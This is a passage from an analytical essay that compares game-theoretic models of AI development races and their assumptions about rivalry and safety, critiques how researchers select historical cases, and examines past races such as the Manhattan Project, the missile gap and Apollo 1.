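| Stafford and colleagues | Depends on enmity and on how many are ahead | Always known | Yes, if enmity is low or early deployment rarely succeeds |
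| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states only | Only if small leads nearly decide the race | Yes, if luck matters enough |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | – | Commitment devices help in some cases |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping | Two firms only | Seeing a rival stop usually lowers it | Yes, with fast detection and enough trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Two firms only | Openness makes pacing easier | Yes, at middling or high hazard |
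| Gan | Yes, in the cases calculated | Not modelled | No |

The three models in which more competitors increase the risk do so for different reasons. In Han and colleagues' model, a larger group is more likely to contain one careless team, which then takes the prize from all the careful ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed. In Gan's model, each new lab adds its own computing power and is one more rival to take the prize from. As the number of labs rises from two to three to four, the share of computing power they put into capability research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent.

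Those percentages rest on the assumption that the labs split a fixed total hazard. If every new lab instead adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

In the 2016 model, adding a team could lower the risk when teams knew only their own capability, because teams differ in ability and a newcomer may be strong enough to take precautions and still win. In Han's and Gan's models, all competitors are equally able, so a newcomer can only add pressure.

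The value of knowing rivals' capabilities in these models depends on what developers can do with the knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how their capabilities compare before making a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide how far to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other throughout and can respond, so openness supports restraint.

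In *Racing to Ruin*, however, when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first undo an agreement to stop early, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again. Gan looks instead at sharing the technology itself and finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly.

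The models disagree most about whether voluntary restraint can last. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs alone cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three slow down. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and the prospect of a renewed race helps deter them from speeding up. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how soon real labs learn about each other's unreleased work and how quickly they can redirect their computing power.

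### A calibrated race: 18 months or 69

Gan also estimates the size of the effect. Racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6 per cent from inputs that include the 18 months and the 75 per cent. Those two inputs are judgments, as are several of the others.

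| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 per cent | Same |
| Chance if regulators cap the risk | 40 per cent | Same; it fixes how productive safety research is |
| Computing power for capability research when racing | 50 per cent | Imposed |
| Prize as a share of what is at stake | 50 per cent | Assumed |
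| Value of a head start | 0.075 a month | Fitted so that racing labs choose 50 per cent |

The result depends mostly on the fitted number, which Gan calls contest sensitivity. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by enough. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent a month, the rate at which labs discount later profits. A lab acting alone requires three times as much, 0.75 per cent, because its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would. At the assumed research share of 50 per cent, though, a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3 per cent. Labs that refuse this delay must have another reason to hurry, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 points to the prize. The contest thus accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed the other two forces can't explain.

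This procedure makes the estimate of how much customers reward an early arrival depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe, though the two have no obvious connection. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a month's delay reduces the hazard by only 1.7 per cent, so the contest has much less to explain, and contest sensitivity on Gan's formula falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.1, instead of 2.5. Evidence on what past leads were worth to AI companies could be used to test the fitted sensitivity, but the calibration uses none.

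When the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of contest sensitivity makes 50 per cent an equilibrium. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so a lab that moves through it faster avoids more of the danger. At nine months, a lab whose rivals stay at 50 per cent does better by slowing almost to a halt or by going at full speed. The median forecasts for this period that Gan cites, also from the AI Futures Project, run from 9 to 18 months, so such a short takeoff is not a remote possibility. There is also no such value when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because the labs would then choose to go faster than assumed even with no prize to win.

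Competition can still matter when the model fails to fit. If contest sensitivity stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. Racing is faster than the common rule in every case that Gan reports, so the direction of the result is much more robust than its size. To reach the 69 months, labs also have to cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power, which is close to stopping. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk is still 47 per cent.

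### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma at all

The calibration assumes that labs hurry because it benefits them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) agrees that people are racing to build AI but argues that this does not show they are in a race, which she defines as a situation where going fast is the best selfish choice. She compares them to cities rushing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If she is right, Gan's fitted number may reflect a mistake by the labs rather than the appeal of a prize.

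Other race models start from the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, begins with a one-round version between the United States and China. In this version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Another RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon), also uses the label "prisoner's dilemma".

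*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, uses a small model to argue that the race is not always a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two sides either builds a superintelligent AI or pauses. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, doom −9 and a joint pause 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win. At a 5 per cent chance of doom, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, which beats a joint pause. Building is also the better reply to a rival that builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, building alone is worth 0.85 − 1.35, or −0.5, so a side that trusts its rival to pause would rather pause too, and the game is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the game changes at a 10 per cent chance of doom. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, it changes at 50 per cent.

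The essay correctly notes that the cost of losing has no effect on where this crossover lies, but that cost still affects what the sides will do. If the chance of doom is 15 per cent and losing is worth −1, a side should pause only if it is at least 63 per cent confident that its rival will too. If losing is worth −2, it needs to be at least 72 per cent confident. Someone who fears a rival's victory can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still sensibly refuse to pause. The essay identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

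Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about states, and call the situation a "trust dilemma". They argue that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* adds that advocates of racing overestimate its private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

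Modellers reply to both camps that one family of models contains all these games. In a numerical example using Han and colleagues' payoff matrix, changing only the risk that a careless team runs changes which game the teams play. At a risk of 0.2, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones, so the teams face no dilemma. At 0.6 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7 it is a stag hunt, because a team facing a careful rival now earns 51 by being careful and only 46 by being careless, although imitation still spreads carelessness. At 0.8 it is still a stag hunt, but imitation spreads carefulness. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms calculate rather than imitate, also contains different games in its three regions.

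So the dispute is mostly about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with losing, and game theory can't settle either question. Predicting behaviour also requires knowing what the developers themselves believe, and they may disagree. In the essay's example, one side puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 15 per cent. The first will build regardless. The second would have paused if the first had been willing to, but since it isn't, both build. A rival can't tell a developer that sincerely thinks disaster unlikely from the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops.

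### What agreement between the models is worth

The models agree on some points. For example, higher enmity never lowers the risk in the 2016 model or in the later models by Stafford and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. These results are closer to one finding than to three independent ones, because all three models define enmity in much the same way, the Emery-Xu model contains the 2016 model as a special case, and Robert Trager worked on both later models.

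Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models differ in a way that could have changed the answer. A better example is the finding that additional developers raise risk. Han and colleagues find this with teams that imitate each other and suffer alone for their own carelessness, and Gan finds it with labs that calculate their choices and all suffer in any catastrophe. The result therefore doesn't depend on careful calculation or a shared disaster. It might still depend on developers being equally capable, since both models assume this and the 2016 model shows that it can matter.

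In every model, competitors gain from being ahead, safety competes with speed in some way, and each company or state acts as a single decision-maker. Agreement among the models can't support these assumptions, because they all share them. If precautions take real developers almost no time, or if employees can force a company to be more careful than its managers would like, all the models could be wrong.

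## How historical case studies reach a conclusion

Researchers can use records of past races to test the assumptions of the race models, because the records contain evidence of what people gave up to go faster, and why. But researchers have to decide which episodes count, which historians to believe and what would have happened without a rival. A mistake in any of these decisions can lead them to see a link between rivalry and carelessness that didn't exist, or to miss a real one.

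*The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, by George and Bennett, describes a procedure that George devised for studying problems such as deterrence. It is *structured* because the researcher asks the same general questions about every case, and *focused* because they look only at the aspects of each case that bear on the theory. One aim was to discourage officials from relying on a single historical analogy when they face a new problem.

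### Defining the population

Before choosing cases, a researcher has to say what they are cases of. Levy explains in *Case Studies* that, on the dominant view, different aspects of the Cuban missile crisis are cases of coercive diplomacy, crisis management and so on, but the crisis itself is not a case. Similarly, the 737 Max could be a case of a firm trying to catch up, a company hiding a fault from its customers, or a regulator missing a fault.

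The *population* is all the episodes that a claim is about. George and Bennett recommend a narrow population, such as protracted military interventions rather than all interventions. For a claim about speed and safety, the population might be commercial races in which a developer could legally skip safety tests. Findings about a narrow population apply to fewer episodes but are more precise.

The choice of cases can determine the conclusion before any research begins. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds no winners that matter in the "races" for electricity, cars and computers. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons are his main exception, because a country either has them or doesn't. By contrast, when the United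 States invented stealth bombers, its rivals' planes were only slightly worse.

Racing looks rare among transformative technologies, since only one of these four examples was a race, but it is common among decisive weapons developed in wartime. Cars also count as a race under the definition used here, because a carmaker that gets ahead takes customers from the others. Alexander's examples are good evidence that most technologies offer countries no winner-takes-all prize, but they don't show whether early carmakers skimped on brakes to beat each other. He also thinks that AI resembles the stealth bomber unless it suddenly starts to improve itself without limit, so the choice of past technologies to compare it with depends partly on a forecast that history can't provide.

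Even a careful definition leaves it unclear whether some cases are part of a study. Seawright and Gerring (2008) point out in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that background cases often play a key, informal role in the analysis. For example, anyone who blames competition from Airbus for Boeing's conduct assumes something about how aircraft makers behave without a close rival, so those other aircraft makers are part of the argument even though nobody has examined them.

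### Choosing among the cases

Researchers studying whether close rivalry causes accidents tend to look at accidents, because these leave behind inquiries, trials and books. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) explains what goes wrong when researchers choose cases by their outcome. The ten races below are invented.

| Race | Rivalry | Outside inspectors | Serious accident |
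|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close | No | Yes |
| B | Close | No | Yes |
| C | Close | No | Yes |
| D | Close | Yes | Yes |
| E | Distant | No | Yes |
| F | Close | Yes | No |
| G | Close | Yes | No |
| H | Close | Yes | No |
| I | Close | No | No |
| J | Distant | Yes | No |

In the table, half of the close races ended in an accident (four of eight), and so did half of the distant ones (one of two). A researcher who studies only the disasters, A to E, finds that four of the five races were close and concludes that rivalry causes accidents. But most of the disasters were close races only because most of the races in the table were close, including four of the five without accidents.

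Leaving out the uneventful races also hides a better explanation, the lack of inspectors. Among the five disasters, a lack of inspectors is as common as rivalry, with each appearing in four. The races without accidents distinguish the two explanations, because four of those five had inspectors. Four of the five uninspected races ended in an accident, compared with one of the five inspected ones.

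Geddes found the same error in respected work. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five had grown fast while their governments kept workers under tight control, and inferred that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7 per cent in the wider sample, where the relationship was slightly negative. She adds that such a simple test can't disprove the theory, since other factors might be masking a real effect.

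The East Asian result shows that researchers can select on the outcome without meaning to. The researchers chose those countries by region, but the region was growing at 5.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America. A study of rivalry that took all its cases from an unusually accident-prone industry would have the same flaw.

Ending a case study at a convenient date is another version of the problem. The economist Albert Hirschman used Chile's history to argue that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His data ended in 1961, after two unusually good years, and by 1973 Chile had hyperinflation. A history of the 737 Max that ended in 2017, its first year in service, would have described a successful effort to catch up.

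Some researchers see uses for cases that all have the same outcome. Geddes herself considers them ideal for working out how something comes about and for suggesting causes, though not for testing whether those causes are right. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise. But according to George and Bennett, Collier and Mahoney deny that a set of cases with one outcome is inherently biased, and think researchers sometimes have good reasons to narrow the range.

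George and Bennett add that a single case can be a strong test if the theory could easily have failed it. Suppose that two firms were level, the prize was huge, safety work was slow and nobody supervised them. If they were careful anyway, that would count heavily against the claim that rivalry leads to corner-cutting, because the claim should be most likely to hold under those conditions. A firm with a long record of caution and little to gain from haste is unlikely to cut corners, so if it did so when a rival appeared, that would be strong support for the claim. A disaster after a close race is a weaker test because the claim could pass it more easily.

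Gisselquist reports in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to picking cases for practical reasons and building the comparison afterwards. That matters because rules for selecting cases differ greatly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions, according to computer simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019).

### Establishing what happened

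Most researchers who compare races rely on historians for the facts, and historians disagree. Suppose races A, B and C each had an accident, and two historians have written about each race. In each pair, one blames the rush to beat a rival and the other blames poor engineering. A researcher who uses one historian per race can put together eight sets of evidence. In one, rivalry caused all three accidents, and in another it caused none, so the researcher could reach either conclusion without misquoting anyone.

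In 1996 the political scientist Ian Lustick criticised how his own field uses historians' work. As George and Bennett summarise his argument, a historian's account depends partly on personal commitments, current politics and choice of method, so researchers who read too narrowly may overstate how well their favourite theory performs. George and Bennett recommend setting out the main disputes between historians and treating each side's view as a hypothesis to test. Richard Smoke, who studied how wars escalate, asked several historians to identify the best accounts of each case and had eight historians review his drafts.

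Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited* proposes stricter rules, which its author compares to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast:

- rely mainly on professional historians rather than social scientists, who may already have picked the facts that suit a theory;
- prefer recent work to old work;
- check that the historian defines key terms in the same way;
- use specific concepts that are easy to measure;
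- give page numbers so that others can check.

The rules can conflict, since an older book may use the more suitable definitions. The author admits to finding the rules hard to follow, and suspects this is because journals and readers reward clear findings over uncertain ones.

Checking original sources can correct errors in later accounts. Many accounts of the 1929 stock market crash blame investors who put up only 10 per cent of the price of their shares and borrowed the rest. Bennett read newspapers from the time and found that investors normally put up 40 to 50 per cent or more, and that banks offered the 10 per cent rate as an emergency measure to stop the crash.

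But original documents can also mislead, because people write them for a purpose. George and Bennett cite research on Lyndon Johnson's decision to send large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. Some of the archives suggest that he carefully sought out every view, but Larry Berman concluded that Johnson had already decided and was consulting people to build support. The minutes of a company's safety review could similarly make a decision look open when it had already been made. George and Bennett endorse a rule from *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), an influential textbook by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, that researchers should always report how their data were created and obtained.

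### Tracing the cause inside a case

*Process tracing* means checking, step by step within one case, whether the proposed cause produced the outcome. The claim about rivalry implies that managers learn a rival is close, believe that safety work will make them lose the lead, and cut some of that work for this reason. It also implies that the missing work would have prevented the accident. Each step should leave evidence, and the explanation fails if any step didn't happen.

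Suppose that in race B the developer cancelled a test in March and first heard of its rival's plans in May. This rival can't have caused the cancellation, even though the race was close and there was an accident. A table that records only "close" and "accident" would not show this.

The researcher also has to trace the other explanations, including those the participants put forward. Perhaps the developer had run out of money, or its engineers thought the test was pointless. Several explanations may be partly right, because people often agree on a decision for different reasons. The finance director may want to save the cost of the test, while the head of sales wants an earlier launch. If the evidence fits two explanations equally well, George and Bennett advise keeping both. Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* also gives guidance on how much detail to go into, when to start and stop,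 and how to deal with *equifinality*, where different causes can lead to the same outcome.

The last step is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and it is usually the weakest. Suppose that a firm planned 12 months of testing, cut it to six when a rival appeared, and later had an accident because of a fault that would have shown up in the ninth month. Blaming the rival assumes that the firm would otherwise have tested for at least nine months. But without a rival, its investors might have seen no urgency and paid for only six months anyway. The counterfactual would be much stronger if the test plan and a budget for it had been approved before the rival appeared, or if the firm had finished its testing on similar projects when it had no rival. Without such evidence, the researcher is only guessing at what the firm would have done.

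A comparison of the same firm before and after a rival arrives holds many things constant, such as its engineers and regulator. George and Bennett say this is often the most readily available or strongest kind of matched comparison. The comparison fails if something else important, such as the firm's management, changed at the same time.

### Comparing across cases

A researcher who can study only two races may try to match them on everything except rivalry. In the invented table, pairs matched this way lead to contradictory conclusions. Races D and J both had inspectors, and only the close one had an accident, so rivalry seems to cause accidents. Races F and J are just as well matched, but neither had an accident, so rivalry seems harmless. Races E and I both lacked inspectors, and only the distant one had an accident, so rivalry seems to prevent accidents. George and Bennett warn that such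 comparisons are weak when a cause only changes the probability of an outcome, or when the researcher has left out an important factor.

The problem grows with the number of possible causes. Two factors that are each present or absent can combine in four ways, and five can combine in 32. A handful of cases leaves most of the 32 without an example. King, Keohane and Verba call a research design indeterminate when its observations can't support all the conclusions drawn from them. Their remedy is to find more observations, which can come from within the same case. A single race includes many decisions about testing, and if rivalry affects those decisions, they should change when the gap between the rivals changes.

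George and Bennett agree that evidence from within a case can make up for a weak comparison, but they object to judging case studies entirely by the conventions of statistics. For instance, process tracing might show that the accident in race D came from a fault that the developer had tested for at length and the inspectors had missed. The comparison of D and J would then be no evidence against rivalry, even though on its own it seems to be.

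The researcher has to ask the same questions of every case for the comparison to work. For races, these might include how large the lead was and whether the developer knew it, what safety work the developer had planned, what it dropped, and who decided. The researcher also needs precise categories. George and Smoke found "success" and "failure" too crude for deterrence, because different types of failure had different explanations. "Accident" may be too crude as well. Shipping a known fault is a different kind of decision from shipping one the company never imagined, and a close rival is a more natural explanation of the first.

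### How AI governance researchers choose their precedents

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, then checked the reference lists of what she found. She excluded works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

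The 43 fall into four groups, covering the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The fourth group, the most optimistic, draws on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and other industries to suggest how AI developers should manage risk. Writers on international security tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Much of the work on institutions is sceptical about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

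Hatz's cases are publications, so her review can't directly test whether rivalry makes anyone careless. The 43 works also aren't 43 independent pieces of historical evidence, because most of them look back at the same few decades of one technology. At least one, by Stafford and colleagues, is a deductive race model. Her selection rules also affect her conclusion that the nuclear analogy is clearly useful to scholars. Someone who studied nuclear history closely and found no lessons for AI policy might well have made no recommendations, and Hatz would then have excluded the work. The review is much better evidence of how scholars use the analogy, which is what she set out to map.

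Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He says he chose them because influential people already want to govern AI the way governments and scientists governed these technologies, and because the four differ enough to offer varied lessons. He concludes that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. Nuclear governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can control. The internet is a better guide if the risks are minimal, and genetic engineering if AI is dangerous but easy to build.

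Vermeer also argues that governance depends on lasting agreement about norms, and some of his cases could have counted against this. In genetic engineering, researchers agreed on a pause in the 1970s and kept to it. Agreement on editing human embryos was weaker, and a Chinese scientist broke the rules in 2018. Encryption controls failed after an early consensus broke down. A technology that governments controlled well despite deep disagreement would have weakened the argument, but Vermeer had no reason to look for one, because his selection rule favours technologies whose governance people remember and want to copy.

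His main table compares the technologies on four characteristics: their risks, whether they have both civilian and military uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether there are physical assets to control. Four yes-or-no characteristics allow 16 combinations, and his four technologies can cover at most four of them. The table doesn't include how close the competition was, although he suggests that international competition might be the greatest source of risk from AI. He also defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls, so an accident in a race with no controls wouldn't count.

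Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology with AI relies heavily on a chapter by Matthijs Maas, who was himself looking for lessons about military AI. The first Broadstreet rule warns against this kind of source, and the danger is real in this field. Hatz and Vermeer both report the view that Hiroshima created a consensus or a public fear that AI lacks. But in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that it is too simple to say the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Röhrlich notes that several leading figures of the period thought they couldn't prevent the spread, and that the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to build.

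Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 forum study, gives the most open account of how the cases were selected. Loke looked for episodes in which private actors coordinated to reduce a technology's risks with little government involvement. Loke spent one to two hours reviewing each of twenty leads and scored it 1, 3 or 5 on each of three criteria. Private leadership and the involvement of technology each counted twice as much as risk to third parties. The top seven made the shortlist, but Loke dropped one for lack of information.

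Loke published the scores, so readers can check how much the weights matter. An effort that scored 5 for private leadership, 5 for technology and 1 for third-party risk would have a weighted average of 4.2. One that scored 5, 1 and 5 in the same order would average 3.4. If third-party risk counted double instead of technology, the two averages would swap.

From the six remaining cases, Loke draws five factors that seem to make self-governance more likely:

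- obvious risks;
- the threat of government action;
- a small field;
- support from gatekeepers such as journals;
- support from respected scientists.

The study was meant to explain why self-governance occurs, but all 20 leads were efforts that did occur. Industries that faced a similar risk and did nothing are missing, so the study can't show that the five factors were less common in those industries. It provides more evidence about why some efforts succeed, because it includes efforts that failed, such as one in nanotechnology, where the risks were less obvious, and one in synthetic biology that lacked gatekeepers' support.

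Loke also reports a case that went against one of the five factors, the threat of regulation. The physicists who kept nuclear research from Germany in 1939–1940 succeeded without any apparent threat of this kind. Loke calls no single factor decisive and warns that the cases, many of them from biotechnology, may not generalise. This caution is justified, since there are only six cases for five factors.

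### Whether AI is too different

Even a sound finding about the past may not apply to AI. George and Bennett warn that generalising to a case outside the study is risky because that case may differ in a factor the researcher never considered. Critics of the nuclear analogy list many such differences, including that AI is software, that companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Julia Morse, in the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future* (2025), similarly argues that institutions grew out of political opportunities and constraints that often fit AI poorly.

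Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even if it isn't very similar to the present case. It can provide concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new rivalry and how it differs from the old one. It can also show what doesn't work, and sometimes the lesson comes from the difference between the cases, as when scholars conclude that inspections designed for uranium would fail for software. Finally, it can make bold proposals more credible. Leading governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, so a similar proposal for AI is not absurd on its face.

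This defence works well for concepts and imagination, which don't have to predict anything, but less well for warnings. The Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. That is a warning for AI only if today's rivals would react similarly. Recognising that nuclear inspections wouldn't work for software takes at least as much knowledge of software as of nuclear history. Hatz also says that these uses benefit from some similarity between the cases.

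The claim that rivalry makes developers careless is a prediction, so past cases used as evidence for it must resemble AI development, but only in the respects that affect carelessness. AI is software, which makes it harder to inspect, but this has little bearing on whether a company shortens its tests when a competitor is close. It matters much more that companies lead AI development, because they answer to customers and investors and can go bankrupt. A well-documented race between aircraft makers could therefore be better evidence on this question than the race for the atomic bomb.

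## What past technology races show about speed and safety

Two of the five cases compared here come from commercial aviation, where companies compete for customers much as AI developers do. The other three are contests between states. These are less like competition between AI companies, but they are documented in inquiries, declassified files and decades of argument among historians. For each case, we need to know how close the rivals were, what they knew of each other, how hostile they were, whether anyone reduced safety because of the rivalry, and who bore the harm.

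### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear of a German bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop fission bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. The warning also helped his campaign to speed up the American work.

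Compton judged Germany's past progress correctly but not its future progress. The historian Mark Walker considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942. By then, however, the German army had concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told officials that he was sceptical about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, put the money into the V-2 rocket instead.

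Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, judge that the Manhattan Project, at 2 billion dollars, was about as large a burden on the American economy as the V-2, at 2 billion marks, was on the German one. German nuclear research cost about 10 million marks, one two-hundredth as much as the V-2. They think Germany would have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs in time, but only if it had started a major effort by about mid-1940.

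Historians still argue about what the German physicists were trying to do. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, calls their work a nuclear weapons programme and says that they knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb programme, so it could not have failed at one. They say the scientists showed an astonishing ignorance of how a bomb works in conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded at Farm Hall, a country house where it held ten of them after the war. Walker's latest book leaves readers to decide whether the scientists "tried", since that depends on what trying means. Both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, so the dispute matters much more for judging Heisenberg than for judging the race.

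The Americans took more than two years to find this out. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress toward a bomb. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat that conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. The following month the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, after inspecting captured laboratories and papers, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one soon.

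The Germans knew even less about the American project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, writes that keeping them ignorant was the main reason for the project's secrecy, but he found very little published research on whether it worked. Popp and colleagues think that German intelligence had no idea of the scale of the American effort. Heisenberg did guess that the Americans were working on a bomb, and Walker reports that he used this to argue for continued funding. Fear of the rival therefore helped scientists on both sides get money, though only the American project produced a bomb.

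The Americans did not slow down when they learned that Germany had dropped out of the race. Their workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, around the time Stimson began to speak of the race as over. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos weapons laboratory once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. The project began because of the German threat, but that threat does not explain why it kept its pace to the end. By then the Americans had another use for the bomb, in the war against Japan.

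The physicists did investigate the worst accident they could imagine. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a fission bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's estimates suggested that it would not. But according to Physics Today, Compton remembered the group concluding that it needed further experiments to be sure, and nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the first bomb test in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full analysis a year later. They found a runaway reaction very unlikely but still called further work highly desirable.

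Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so a race with Germany doesn't seem to explain why the physicists went ahead without those safety measurements. The war with Japan may have made them unwilling to wait, or they may have thought the danger too remote to matter. Bethe took the second view, saying in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

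A race also cannot explain two fatal accidents at Los Alamos, because both happened after Japan announced its surrender. Harry Daghlian in August 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946 each received a lethal dose of radiation while handling a plutonium core. People who work with a dangerous technology every day can become careless even when they have no rival.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled Air Force and CIA estimates of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. If the estimates had been right, a surprise attack could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 found four Soviet ICBMs, when the United States had about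 forty.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped sustain the mistake by falsely boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, officials in Washington also prolonged it by keeping the true figures secret for years and sidelining the Army and the Navy, which doubted that there was a gap.

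The article argues that the build-up hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. This harm differs from the one in most race models. Models that measure safety by the winner's precautions would show no harm if a developer rushed to create a dangerous technology but tested it thoroughly. The article may overstate what the scare caused. The United States first tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, before anyone was talking about a missile gap, so the scare explains the size and haste of the build-up better than why it began.

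The Soviet Union, which really was behind, provides a clearer example of recklessness. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad while technicians were repairing it with its tanks full of fuel, killing at least 74 people. The American lead gave the Soviet Union a reason to want the missile quickly, but the deadline came from the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces and died in the explosion, was pressing for a launch before that date.

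### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the cabin held pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure and too much flammable material, and the crew needed at least 90 seconds to remove the hatch. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by.

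The committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency". NASA, the American space agency, had used pure oxygen safely for years and stopped noticing the danger, even though it had paid for research on oxygen fires. The head of the company that built the spacecraft similarly told Time that tests on the launch pad had seemed "almost mundane and routine". NASA had chosen even the slow hatch for safety, because it feared that a quick-opening one might open by accident in space.

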